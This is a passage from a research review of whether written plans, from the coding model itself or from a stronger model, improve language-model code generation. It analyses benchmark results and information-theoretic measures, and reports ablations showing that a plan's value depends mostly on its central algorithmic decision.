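Jin and colleagues tested whether an outline in the right format helps regardless of which model wrote it. They gave all six coders SCoTs from two sources, GPT-5-Mini and MSCoT, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model further trained on 84,000 structured plans. Both filled in the same template, but GPT-5-Mini's SCoTs averaged 380 tokens and MSCoT's averaged 150. The test used HumanEval-XL, a version of HumanEval in 12 programming languages.

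Plans (SCoTs) written by GPT-5-Mini raised pass@1 by 4.7 points on average, while those written by MSCoT lowered it by 2.8. These averages count some programming languages twice, because most rows labelled as statically typed languages cover all 12 languages. Counting each language once gives about +5.2 and −2.2, so the direction of each effect is the same. Five coding models did worse with MSCoT's plans than with no plan, and GPT-3.5 barely changed. GPT-5 did worse with either planner, losing 4.3 points with MSCoT and 1.5 with GPT-5-Mini.

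The sample is also smaller than the 164 problems per language that Jin and colleagues report. *HumanEval-XL* (Peng, Chai and Li, 2024) describes 22,080 prompts across 23 natural languages and 12 programming languages, or 80 problems for each combination. The published scores also differ by multiples of 1/80, which is consistent with a sample of 80.

An earlier paper by four of the same researchers, *MSCoT* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025), reported that MSCoT raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on HumanEval-XL from 61.6% to 72.3%. In the later study, with the same planner, coder and benchmark, the score fell from 64.2% to 60.4%. The main difference is in the scoring, since the earlier paper gave the coder a plan only if its first program had failed the tests. A plan therefore couldn't replace a correct program with a wrong one, and every failed problem got a second attempt. Under that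 rule, even the prompt "Let's think step by step" added 5.6 points. Users without tests can't tell which programs need a second attempt, and if they give every problem a plan, the later result is the better guide.

The two-planner test shows that a shared template is not enough. GPT-5-Mini's plans were longer and came from a more capable model, so the test does not show which difference mattered. Jin and colleagues inferred plan quality from the coders' scores and did not separately check whether the plans were correct.

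### Why the information gain is zero

Jin and colleagues explain all these results with the conditional mutual information $I(Y;C|X)$, which measures how much a plan C reduces uncertainty about the correct program Y once the problem text X is known. They say that good plans make this quantity large and that bad plans can raise the remaining uncertainty $H(Y|X,C)$. Neither claim holds for a plan that a model computes from the problem text alone.

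Suppose the planner reads X and uses nothing else except the random draws that select its tokens. Once the problem text is fixed, the chance that it writes a particular plan c does not depend on which program y is the correct one, so $p(c|x,y) = p(c|x)$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(y|x,c) = \frac{p(y|x)\,p(c|x,y)}{p(c|x)} = p(y|x)$$

The plan does not change the probabilities of the possible correct programs, so H(Y|X,C) equals H(Y|X) and the information gain is zero, however good the plan is.

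*Probe Before You Preach* (2026) reports the same result for a different task, diagnosing a pupil's misunderstanding of algebra. When a model reasons at length about one answer from the pupil, its reasoning adds no Shannon information about the misunderstanding beyond what the answer contained, though more of the pupil's work could add some.

Plans evidently help, so the formula must measure something else. Shannon's entropy describes the uncertainty of an ideal reader with unlimited computing power, who has already drawn every conclusion the problem text permits. A plan based only on that text adds nothing for such a reader, even if it comes from a much better-trained model than the coder. The gain can be above zero only if the plan contains information from outside the problem text. The plans that Jiang and colleagues derived from reference programs do, because they depend on Y itself.

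The formula also fails if Y is the program that the coder actually writes. The information gain would then usually be positive, but it would measure the plan's influence rather than its value. A plan that reliably led the coder to one particular wrong program would score very well.

The formula can't describe harm either. Extra text never raises Shannon uncertainty on average, so H(Y|X,C) can't exceed H(Y|X), and MSCoT's plans cannot have lowered scores in the way that Jin and colleagues suggest. To describe harm, one has to bring in the probability $q$ that the real coder assigns to the correct program:

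$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y|X,C)] = H(Y|X,C) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big]$$

The left side is the coder's average surprisal at the correct program. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the coder's probabilities are from those of the ideal reader, and it is zero only when they match. For plans computed from the problem text, the first term on the right equals H(Y|X), so a plan can help or hurt only by moving the coder's probabilities closer to the ideal reader's or further from them.

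### Saved computation and usable information

A plan can give the model writing the code the result of work it would otherwise have to do as it codes. These language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Long chains of dependent steps are hard to fit into one pass, but a model can write down an intermediate result and read it back later.

The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results for transformers without intermediate text place them within TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. With unlimited intermediate text, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer, by using the text as the machine's memory. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the model gains little if the number of intermediate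 steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, the model can follow a simple machine through a long series of state changes. It could not do this otherwise, assuming that two complexity classes are different, as most theorists think.

These theorems concern what is possible as inputs grow, so they do not predict how much a ten-line plan will help. Code also serves as intermediate text, because a model using direct generation can build on the lines it has already written. With a plan, the model can do some of the work before the first line of code commits the program to an approach, or another model can do that work if the plan is external.

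Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a measure that counts such work. They replace the ideal reader with a limited one, who must choose a prediction rule f from a set $\mathcal{V}$. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any rule in the set can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

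Usable information is how much this figure falls when the reader receives a text. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, the measure reduces to Shannon's.

An encrypted message illustrates the difference between Shannon information and usable information, which is what a reader with limited computing power can extract. By Shannon's measure, decrypting the message adds nothing, because a reader with unlimited computing power could have recovered the plain text anyway. But a real reader can learn almost nothing from the message until it is decrypted. Shannon information obeys the data processing inequality, a theorem by which no computation on a text can increase the information the text carries about something else. Computation can, however, increase usable information. A plan is like the decrypted message, because the problem text already implied the algorithm but the coder may have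 been unable to work it out.

For plans, the relevant quantity is what C adds for a reader who already has X. *Conditional probing* (2021) supplies that version:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(C \to Y|X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X,C)$$

*REV* (2022) evaluates written explanations of answers, from both models and people. It scores each one on what it adds beyond a restatement of the question and the answer. A similar test for plans could compare each plan with a paraphrase of the problem.

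If a coder gives the correct program for a problem a probability of 1/4 without a plan and 1/2 with one, the surprise falls from 2 bits to 1, so the plan was worth 1 bit on that problem. If a misleading plan cuts the probability from 1/4 to 1/16, the surprise rises to 4 bits, and the plan was worth −2 bits. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) defines such a score for single cases and notes that it can be negative, although the average cannot.

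The average can't be negative because Xu and colleagues require that the limited reader always be able to ignore the extra text, a condition they call optional ignorance. A model can often meet this condition by setting some of its weights to zero, so that the text has no effect. But a coder that receives a plan in its prompt has fixed weights and is usually instructed to follow the plan, so there is no guarantee that it can ignore the plan and write what it would have written alone. Usable information therefore measures what the best reader in the set could gain from a plan. A particular coder can gain less, or even do worse with the plan, as five of the six coders did with MSCoT's plans.

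*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), a more recent proposal, also assumes readers with limited computing power, but it measures how much structure they can learn from a dataset, so the measure is more useful for choosing training data than for judging a plan in a prompt.

Estimating usable information directly would require the probabilities that a coder assigns to known correct programs, with and without the plan. The estimate would still be imperfect, because the reference solution is usually only one of many correct programs.

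## Plans written by the model itself and plans from a stronger model

When a model writes its own plan, the plan contains only what the model could work out from the problem text, whereas a plan from a stronger model can also include something the first model would have missed. Comparing results from the two kinds of plan helps separate the effect of planning first from the effect of receiving a better idea.

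The broadest comparison is the November 2026 study by Wang and colleagues. Their main experiments used 15 models. Twelve came from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, six with up to 12 billion parameters and six with 14 to 32 billion. The other three, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, were much stronger.

Each planner wrote three plans per task, using its server's default sampling settings and a limit of 2,048 tokens, and the researchers kept every plan. The coders used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The reported score for generation with plans is the average over the three plans, while direct generation produced one program per task. Thinking mode was off. The tasks included 175 from LiveCodeBench and 217 from Code2Bench.

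### Own plans against no plan

Wang and colleagues mostly compare planners with one another, but their tables also include scores for models working from their own plans and with no plan. Fourteen of the 15 models have both scores. The table gives pass@1 in percent and changes in percentage points.

| Model | LiveCodeBench: direct | Own plan | Change | Code2Bench: direct | Own plan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
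| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | +0.4 | 24.9 | 22.6 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.6 | 26.3 | +1.7 | 24.9 | 27.0 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.0 | 30.3 | +2.3 | 32.3 | 32.4 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.4 | 31.6 | +4.2 | 29.5 | 30.6 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.9 | 48.2 | +1.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.7 | 66.9 | +1.1 | 36.9 | 41.2 | +4.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.9 | 17.1 | −1.7 | 21.2 | 18.1 | −3.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 25.1 | −0.6 | 28.6 | 25.2 | −3.4 |
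| Gemma-3-27B | 30.3 | 27.6 | −2.7 | 30.9 | 27.0 | −3.8 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 23.4 | 19.4 | −4.0 | 24.9 | 18.4 | −6.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 29.1 | 25.9 | −3.2 | 28.6 | 23.3 | −5.2 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 32.6 | 29.5 | −3.0 | 30.4 | 28.3 | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.7 | 50.7 | −3.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.1 | 56.6 | −8.6 | 36.4 | 35.5 | −0.9 |

Plans written by the model itself raised the score in 11 of the 28 settings (six on LiveCodeBench and five on Code2Bench) and lowered it in the other 17. The average change was −1.1 points on LiveCodeBench and −1.4 on Code2Bench.

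The results differ by model family. Every Gemma, Ministral and DeepSeek model did worse with its own plans on both benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Sol and four of the five Qwen models did better on both. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, did slightly better on LiveCodeBench and worse on Code2Bench.

Several of the changes are tiny. Qwen3-4B's gain on LiveCodeBench is two runs out of 525. On Code2Bench, Qwen3-14B gained one run out of 651 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost one. The tables have no confidence intervals. If gains and losses were equally likely in every setting, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would happen about 35% of the time, so the overall count is weak evidence that models' own plans do harm. The differences between model families are harder to attribute to chance, since Gemma, Ministral and DeepSeek models scored lower with their own plans in all 16 of their settings, though these results aren't independent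 because the models worked on the same problems.

The largest change was on LiveCodeBench, where DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost the equivalent of 15 of the 175 problems. By the usual approximation for McNemar's test, a net loss of 15 in a single run would be statistically significant if the plans changed the result on at most 58 problems.

### What counts against the plan in this comparison

Chance affected the plans more than the direct programs. A planner that samples its tokens sometimes produces a poor plan, while a coder that uses greedy decoding produces its most likely program. Default sampling settings may also differ between model families, which could explain part of the pattern across families.

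The token limits also differed, at 2,048 for a plan and 8,192 for a coder's answer. A plan that reached its limit would stop partway through the algorithm. This probably happened rarely, because the prompt asks for a short plan and the structured plans in Jin and colleagues' study were far shorter than the limit.

The planning prompt is probably a bigger problem. It requires the response to begin with the words "Final plan:" and forbids deliberation and self-correction. With thinking mode off, the planner has to choose an algorithm before it has written any reasoning. In direct generation, a model could discuss the problem before writing its program, because the scoring software took the last code block in the answer. A model that did this was also planning, and it had more freedom to revise its plan. That may be why DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost so much.

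All of this puts the self-written plan at a disadvantage, and a fairer test might turn some of the small losses into gains. This disadvantage matters less when comparing planners with one another, because they all had the same prompt and length limit.

### Plans from another model

Wang and colleagues first paired models of similar strength, in four groups by size and a fifth for the three strongest models. In 27 of 44 comparisons, a coder did at least as well with another model's plans as with its own, and they conclude that planning and coding can largely be separated. But coders often did worse with their own plans than with no plan, so matching that result doesn't show that another model's plans help. Compared with direct generation, the other model's plans improved results in 16 of the 44 pairs, made no difference in one and worsened them in 27. Four of the 16 gains came from GPT-5.6-Sol's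 plans. These results give little reason to expect better code from switching to a planner of similar ability.

Plans from clearly stronger models, by contrast, almost always helped. Wang and colleagues gave plans from Qwen3.5-27B and the three strongest models to 12 code-writing models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Excluding the two settings where Qwen3.5-27B planned for itself, the plans beat direct generation in 91 of 94 settings. The table shows some of the LiveCodeBench results, including pairs from the group of strongest models. A dash marks a pair the study did not test.

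| Coder | Direct | Own plan | Qwen3.5-27B's plan | V4-Pro's plan | V4.1-Flash's plan | GPT-5.6-Sol's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.9 | 17.1 | 25.1 | 28.0 | 27.2 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 37.7 | 42.7 | 41.0 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.4 | 31.6 | 40.2 | 42.1 | 44.6 | 53.5 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 32.6 | 29.5 | 38.5 | 42.9 | 44.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.9 | 48.2 | (own) | 52.0 | 55.8 | 68.0 |
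| Qwen3.8-27B | 58.3 | – | 50.9 | 55.2 | 59.4 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.1 | 56.6 | – | 56.6 | (own) | 73.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.7 | 66.9 | – | 60.0 | 65.0 | (own) |

With GPT-5.6-Sol's plans, Qwen3-4B solved about 45 more problems than it did alone, which closed around 60% of the gap between the two models' direct scores. On Code2Bench, GPT-5.6-Sol's plans raised Qwen3-4B's score by only 9.7 points, from 24.9% to 34.6%. GPT-5.6-Sol's direct score there is only 36.9%, so its plans could add much less.

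All three losses among the 94 settings involved Qwen3.8-27B, the coder with the highest direct score of the 12. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.5-27B's plans lowered its score from 58.3% to 50.9%, a loss of 13 problems, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's plans lowered it by 3 points. On Code2Bench, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's plans lowered its score by half a point. With each of the four planners, the coder scored 3 to 5 points higher on LiveCodeBench than the planner did with its own plans, whether or not that beat Qwen3.8-27B's direct score.

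These results suggest that a plan helps when it contains something about the problem that the coder couldn't produce alone. A strong planner finds algorithms that a weak coder misses, so the gains outnumber the regressions. When the planner is weaker than the coder, the coder often receives a wrong algorithm for a problem it would have solved without the plan. A model that writes its own plan gains or loses little, which fits the small and mixed changes in the first table.

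"Stronger" here has to mean better at planning, which direct scores predict imperfectly. GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash have almost the same direct score on LiveCodeBench. But GPT-5.6-Sol's plans raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to 73.0%, more than either model achieved alone, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's plans slightly lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's score. Ministral-3-8B codes better than Qwen3-8B without a plan, but both models did better with Qwen3-8B's plans than with Ministral's. In nine of the ten groupings that Wang and colleagues tested, one planner was the best for every coder in the group.

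One LiveCodeBench problem shows how two models of this kind can complement each other. It concerns the smallest and largest elements of all subsequences with at most k elements. Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B both failed it with direct generation. Qwen3-8B's plan was to sort the array and count how often each element is the minimum or maximum. In the sorted array, an element with i others before it is the maximum of

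$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{i}{j}$$

subsequences, so the program never has to list them. Qwen3-8B couldn't turn this plan into a correct program, but Ministral-3-8B could. Ministral's own plan used dynamic programming and failed with both coders. Across the whole benchmark, though, Ministral scored 28.95% with Qwen3-8B's plans and 29.14% without them, so regressions elsewhere cancelled such successes.

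### What happens when the coder improves

If the rule is right, a plan should become less valuable as the coder using it gets better. Wang and colleagues' training experiment tests this, although they ran it for another purpose. They trained three small coders on a million programming examples that did not include plans, and compared each coder before and after training, giving it the same plans from four planners both times.

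Training raised the score without a plan in five of six combinations of coder and benchmark. In 19 of the 20 corresponding comparisons, plans then added less to the score. For example, on LiveCodeBench, training raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's score from 14.3% to 20.0% without a plan, and from 34.5% to 37.3% with GPT-5.6-Sol's plans. The gain from the plans therefore fell from 20.2 points to 17.3.

In the sixth combination, training lowered Gemma-3-4B's score on LiveCodeBench from 18.9% to 13.7%, and its gain from having a plan grew with all four planners. The 23 matches out of 24 are weaker evidence than they appear, because each direct score is the baseline for four comparisons. If a direct score happened to be too high, all four plans would look less useful.

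### Independent tests with correct plans

*Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) is an independent test of 19 models on 83 contest problems. It used editorials, the explanations of a solution that organisers publish after a contest, rather than short plans. Each model wrote C++ programs in three conditions: with no editorial, with an editorial it had written itself, and with one by the person who set or tested the problem.

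Average pass@1 was 23.2% with direct generation, 23.1% with the model's own editorial and 37.7% with the expert's. Own editorials raised the scores of eight models, lowered those of ten and left one unchanged, while expert editorials raised the scores of all 19. GPT-5, the best model, solved 56 problems directly, 57 with its own editorials and 69 with the experts'. Wang and colleagues' tables show much the same contrast for different problems, a different programming language and mostly different models.

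In the same study, three other coders received editorials written by five strong models. Each coder did at least as well with any of these as with its own editorials, and some pairings did better than the same coder with expert editorials. As in Wang and colleagues' main comparison, a coder's own plans are a weak baseline, because they had lowered the scores of all three coders.

*Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, likewise found no notable gain from a model's own editorials. It used problems A to F, in rising difficulty, from 200 AtCoder beginner contests. The ordinary solution prompt already asked for an analysis of the problem before the code, so the baseline was a kind of plan-then-code prompting. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether a separate, longer explanation added anything, rather than whether planning helps.

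Official AtCoder editorials did help in that study, but unevenly. On easy problems, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model QwQ-32B gained little, as one would expect if they could already produce the right algorithm. They gained more on harder problems, and the two models' scores became similar. Even with a correct editorial, they failed to solve many of the hardest problems, so being given the algorithm was not always enough. Zhang and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B editorials written by other models. It scored nearly as well with those from reasoning models as with the official ones.

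Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had already found this gap between a model's own plans and correct ones in a much weaker model. In *LLM-Assisted Code Cleaning For Training Accurate Code Generators*, they trained CodeLlama-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, to write a plan before each program, and tested it on 109 programming-contest problems from CodeContests. To produce the correct plans, they had a language model split working solutions into small functions and describe each function in plain language.

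Pass@100 was 15.4% with the model's own plans and 28.1% with the correct ones. A version of the model trained on the same restructured programs, but without plans, scored 17.8%, so learning to plan made the model slightly worse unless it was given a correct plan. These percentages are not comparable with pass@1. The correct plans also revealed how a working program divides the task. Like the results with plans that Jiang and colleagues derived from reference programs, the 28.1% measures how well a model codes when given an outline of the answer, which no planner would have for a new problem.

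Jiang and colleagues also had code-davinci-002 write plans for its upgraded successor, text-davinci-003, which did about as well with these plans as with its own. Here too, a planner no stronger than the coder offered no clear advantage.

The pattern also holds in mathematics. *Efficient LLM Collaboration via Planning* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) tested every pairing of GPT-4o-mini and two small Llama models on 500 problems. Short guidelines from GPT-4o-mini raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's score from 42.8% to 53.0% and the 1-billion-parameter Llama's from 25.2% to 36.4%. Guidelines from a smaller model lowered the larger model's score in all three pairings. With its own guidelines, GPT-4o-mini gained 2.4 points, while the Llamas lost 5.2 and 2.0.

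One result in that study fits the pattern less well. When the smallest Llama wrote down only the goal of a problem, without a method, its score rose from 25.2% to 30.2%. A weak model may be able to restate what a problem requires even when it can't say how to solve it.

### A stronger planner that did not help

Plans from a stronger model do not always improve the code. In *Review Beats Planning*, Jan Miller (2026) used Qwen3-32B to write plans for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. On HumanEval+, Qwen3-32B scored 84.1% alone and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 78.0%. With the larger model's plans, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 75.6%.

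Miller attributes the result to 15 regressions against 14 improvements. These counts imply a net loss of one problem, but a drop from 78.0% to 75.6% is a net loss of four out of 164, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. Either way, the difference is small enough to be due to chance, so the result is better evidence that the plans failed to help than that they did harm.

According to Miller's breakdown, seven of the regressions came from missing imports. The planner suggested a library function, and the coder used it without importing the library. Five more came from bugs the coder introduced while following a sound approach. In these cases the plan was workable, but it moved the coder away from a program it could already write correctly. This matters on HumanEval+, which is easy enough that the coder solved 128 of the problems without help.

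The larger model did help when Miller had it review the coder's finished program for bugs, which raised the score to 87.8%. So a good plan has to meet the rule's condition, but meeting it does not guarantee a gain. The planner's advantage must also be one that a plan can convey before any code exists.

### Large gains from self-written plans

The clearest result on the other side comes from Silva and Perera's April 2026 paper, *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code*. In that paper, adding a planning step alone raised the pass@1 of OpenAI's gpt-5-mini from 27.93% to 43.24%. The paper gives the gain as "+15.31%", meaning percentage points; the relative gain was 55%.

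The experiment used the 37 hardest of 80 recent LiveCodeBench problems, with three runs per problem. The model passed 31 of the 111 runs (27.93%) when it wrote code directly and 48 (43.24%) when it used a plan. Letting the model revise its plan twice, without running any code, raised the pass rate to 48.65%.

With only 37 problems, the size of the effect is very uncertain. In a single run, a net gain of six problems would be significant under the exact McNemar test only if the model still solved every problem it had solved without the plan. Silva and Perera report standard deviations of 3 to 5 points, but these measure only the variation between runs, not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

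Silva and Perera's setting was also unusual. They replaced the sample inputs and outputs in the problem text with descriptions of the format. Both the baseline and the planning version used this altered text, so the comparison is fair, but it does not show how much a plan helps when the examples are present. They tested the planning step separately only on gpt-5-mini, with reasoning effort set to "minimal".

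That setting may explain much of the gain. A model that can reason at length, but has been told to reason very little, may start coding before it has found an algorithm. Asking for a plan lets it do some of the missing reasoning. If so, the rule needs a small amendment, because a plan can also supply reasoning that the coder is capable of but would not otherwise have done.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also turned thinking mode off and found mostly small changes or losses. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports changes of only −0.6 to +1.9 points when two other models were asked to write their own plans. The instructions may matter, since Wang and colleagues' prompt didn't allow the model to deliberate before writing the plan.

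In Hadhoud and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1 gained about as much as gpt-5-mini. It solved 24 of the 83 problems directly and 38 after writing its own editorials, a rise of 16.9 percentage points. With the experts' editorials, it solved 36. By the usual approximation, the gain from its own editorials is statistically significant unless R1 failed, when using them, at least 19 of the 24 problems it had solved directly. R1 reasons at length before it answers, so writing an editorial first may have helped only by giving it a second round of reasoning. But other reasoning models in the study did worse with their own editorials. OpenAI's o3 solved five fewer problems and GPT-OSS-120B eight fewer, so a second round of reasoning does not reliably help.

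## Which property of a plan changes the result

A stronger model's plan differs from a weaker model's own plan in several ways at once. It may be more specific, better organised, or more often correct, and comparing planners doesn't show which difference changes the result. In September 2026, Pan and colleagues published an experiment that changes the text of a plan one property at a time.

### The intervention

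The plans in this experiment are blocks of comments written by three strong models (Grok-4.1-Fast, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Claude-Opus-4.7) as they solved LiveCodeBench problems in Python. Their prompt required 5 to 15 lines of comments before any code, covering the general approach, key observations, edge cases and running time. The researchers kept only the comments and placed them at the start of a weaker model's answer, as if that model had already written them. The weaker model then continued from there. The four weaker models were Gemma-4-E4B-IT, Qwen3-8B, Seed-Coder-8B and CodeGeeX4-9B, which makes 12 pairings of planner and coder.

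Pan and colleagues count a block as correct if the planner's own program passed the tests. This is a proxy, since a planner can describe a sound algorithm and then make a mistake in the code.

The baseline is also unusual because the coder received the same prompt as the planner and therefore wrote its own comment block before the code. The experiment thus compares external plans with self-written ones on the same problems. The choice of baseline matters little for these four coders, because their scores with their own blocks were within 3 points of their scores with direct generation.

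The table gives the change in pass@1 in percentage points, averaged over the 12 pairings. The difficulty columns average the published results for each pairing.

| Text at the head of the answer | All | Easy | Medium | Hard | Significant pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct block | +17.2 | +12.3 | +23.9 | +13.2 | 12 |
| Correct block, lines shuffled | +11.7 | +5.6 | +19.0 | +9.3 | 10 |
| Random text of the same length | −17.9 | −32.1 | −10.1 | −7.5 | 12 |
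| Block for a different problem | −20.8 | −36.0 | −13.3 | −8.2 | 12 |
| Block from a failed solution | +0.1 | – | – | – | 0 |

The first four rows cover only the problems that the planner solved, between 757 and 892 of the 1,055 in the benchmark. The last row covers problems the planner failed. Users don't know in advance which plans are right, so the more practical figure is the gain from all of a planner's plans, right or wrong, which averaged 14.0 points.

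Correct blocks helped in every pairing, by 8.3 to 25.9 points. CodeGeeX4-9B, the coder with the lowest baseline, gained 22.8 points on average, and Gemma-4-E4B-IT, the coder with the highest, gained 12.6. With Grok's correct blocks, 89 of 870 problems went from fail to pass for at least three of the four coders, and only 3 went from pass to fail.

One LeetCode problem shows what a block can contribute. A typist may have held down one key for too long, and the program must count the strings the typist could have intended. A run of L identical letters leaves L − 1 shorter possibilities, and only one run can be too long, so the possibilities add up:

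$$1 + \sum_i (L_i - 1)$$

For "abbcccc", the runs have lengths 1, 2 and 4, and the answer is 1 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 5. Without help, Qwen3-8B multiplied the run lengths, which gives 8. It wrote the correct sum when given Gemini's comments, which included the formula. In all 12 pairings, the coder solved this problem with the planner's comments but not with its own.

### Why the failed solutions prove little

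Blocks from failed solutions have the same form as correct blocks, and they made no significant difference in any pairing. On its own, this is weak evidence that a plan has to be correct. The problems that a strong planner fails to solve are hard, and the coders solved only 1.4% to 10.8% of them with their own blocks, so a misleading plan could hardly lower their scores. We also cannot tell whether the coders could have solved these problems with a correct plan. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and rely mainly on other conditions.

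The researchers tested random text and blocks for other problems on problems the planner had solved, so those tests avoid this weakness. Both made results much worse, so the gain can't come merely from putting more text, or comment-like text, before the code. Results worsened most on easy problems, which the coder could often have solved without help.

When Pan and colleagues compared the two kinds of irrelevant text directly, 946 of about 10,000 paired results passed only with random text and 650 passed only with comments for another problem. They conclude that coders tend to follow what they read, since a coherent plan for the wrong problem does more harm than random text. But the difference is only 2.9 percentage points, and most of the harm also occurs with random text, which contains no plan to follow.

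Some of that damage could occur because the irrelevant text replaces the coder's own comments. This is plausible for Gemma-4-E4B-IT, which lost 14.5 points in a separate test when the prompt forbade comments. The other three coders changed by 2 points or less in that test, so for them the irrelevant text itself must be harmful. Perhaps a model is more likely to write a poor program after an opening that is nonsense.

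### Changing one decision

The most convincing test uses the same problems and nearly the same text. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite edited its own correct blocks to put one wrong decision in each, such as an unsuitable algorithm or a reversed condition. The edits changed an average of 2.3 of about 10 lines and kept the length, the number of lines and the confident tone. The researchers checked 50 of the edited blocks by hand.

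| Coder | Own block | Correct block | Block with one wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6 | 70.8 | 48.2 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 43.9 | 58.3 | 41.9 |
| CodeGeeX4-9B | 26.4 | 52.3 | 28.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-IT | 71.3 | 85.2 | 74.2 |
| Average | 48.8 | 66.7 | 48.2 |

On average, one wrong decision removed the whole gain, and the drop from the correct block was significant for all four coders. Differences in difficulty or style can't explain the drop. Most of each block was still accurate, so a plan's value must depend heavily on its central decision. In the typing problem, that decision is to add instead of multiply.

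Coders given a plan with a wrong decision still passed 28% to 74% of the problems. This is surprisingly high, because a coder that faithfully carried out an unsuitable algorithm should fail nearly every time. Either the coders often departed from the plan, or many of the edits did less damage than intended. The hand-checked sample makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Only Qwen3-8B did significantly worse with these plans than with its own comments.

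Skarich (2026) found in *Poison Valleys*, a study of code repair, that a wrong idea does more harm in some parts of the prompt than in others. Skarich gave models a bug report, an explanation of the bug and a plan for fixing it, with a plausible misconception in the explanation, the plan or both. One of the two tasks was a shortest-path search in which the permitted roads depend on where a route began. A wrong plan was to run the ordinary search and then reject any winning route that breaks the rules. This fails because the search has by then discarded longer routes that would have been allowed.

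On this task, 53.4% of the repairs failed when only the explanation was wrong, and 83.0% failed when only the plan was wrong. On the other task, a queue stored on disk, the failure rates were 21.9% and 54.7%. After balancing the mix of models and misconceptions, Skarich puts the differences at 28.9 and 32.2 percentage points. Adding the matching wrong explanation to a wrong plan raised the failure rates by only 2.2 and 6.3 points.

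When the explanation and the plan conflicted, the code therefore depended more on the plan. But the code did not always follow the plan, since 45% of the queue repairs succeeded despite a wrong one. These results come from only two tasks, so the size of the effect could easily differ on others.

### Wording, detail and order

Pan and colleagues also had a model rewrite correct blocks in four ways that kept them correct, then tested the rewrites on two coders. The table shows the change from the original block, in percentage points.

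| Rewrite | Qwen3-8B | Seed-Coder-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Different words | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| About half the length | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Tentative tone ("maybe", "I think") | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| Vague about algorithms and conditions | −7.0 | −5.3 |

Only making the block vague clearly lowered both coders' scores. Even then, they seem to have kept more than half of the 17.2 and 14.4 points that correct blocks had added. A vague block might still name the right family of algorithms, which could be enough for a coder that can fill in the details. Shortening the block made no consistent difference. This fits the early result of Jiang and colleagues, whose plans worked as well with only a few keywords per step.

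Order mattered more than wording, but less than correctness. With the lines of each correct block in random order, the coders kept 68% of the gain overall, about 80% on medium problems and less than half on easy ones. The lines therefore seem to work largely as separate hints, since shuffling should have destroyed most of their value if each step relied on the one before. A line that names the right data structure or describes an edge case is useful wherever it appears.

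Shuffling may do unusually little harm to the blocks in this experiment. The planner was prompted for observations and edge cases, which have no natural order, and not for steps. The main points in the published block for the typing problem are also numbered, so a coder could restore their order. Shuffling would probably do more harm to an SCoT plan, because a line's position and indentation show which loop or branch it belongs to.

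Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, shuffled much longer texts. They randomly reordered the lines of reasoning traces that three models had written for contest problems from CodeElo, then had each model write the program immediately from its own shuffled trace. The scores fell from 55.9% to 46.3%, from 50.3% to 43.4% and from 63.5% to 61.0%. Their abstract gives the loss from shuffling lines as less than 0.5 points, which doesn't hold for these code results.

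Still, the traces with shuffled lines kept between 76% and 96% of the gain over writing the program without a trace, where the models scored 7.6%, 21.8% and 0%. Shuffling all the words of a trace lowered scores far more, to 0.25% for one model. The content of a line evidently needs to stay intact even when its position doesn't matter much. A long trace may also repeat its main conclusions or include draft code, which would make it more robust than a short plan.

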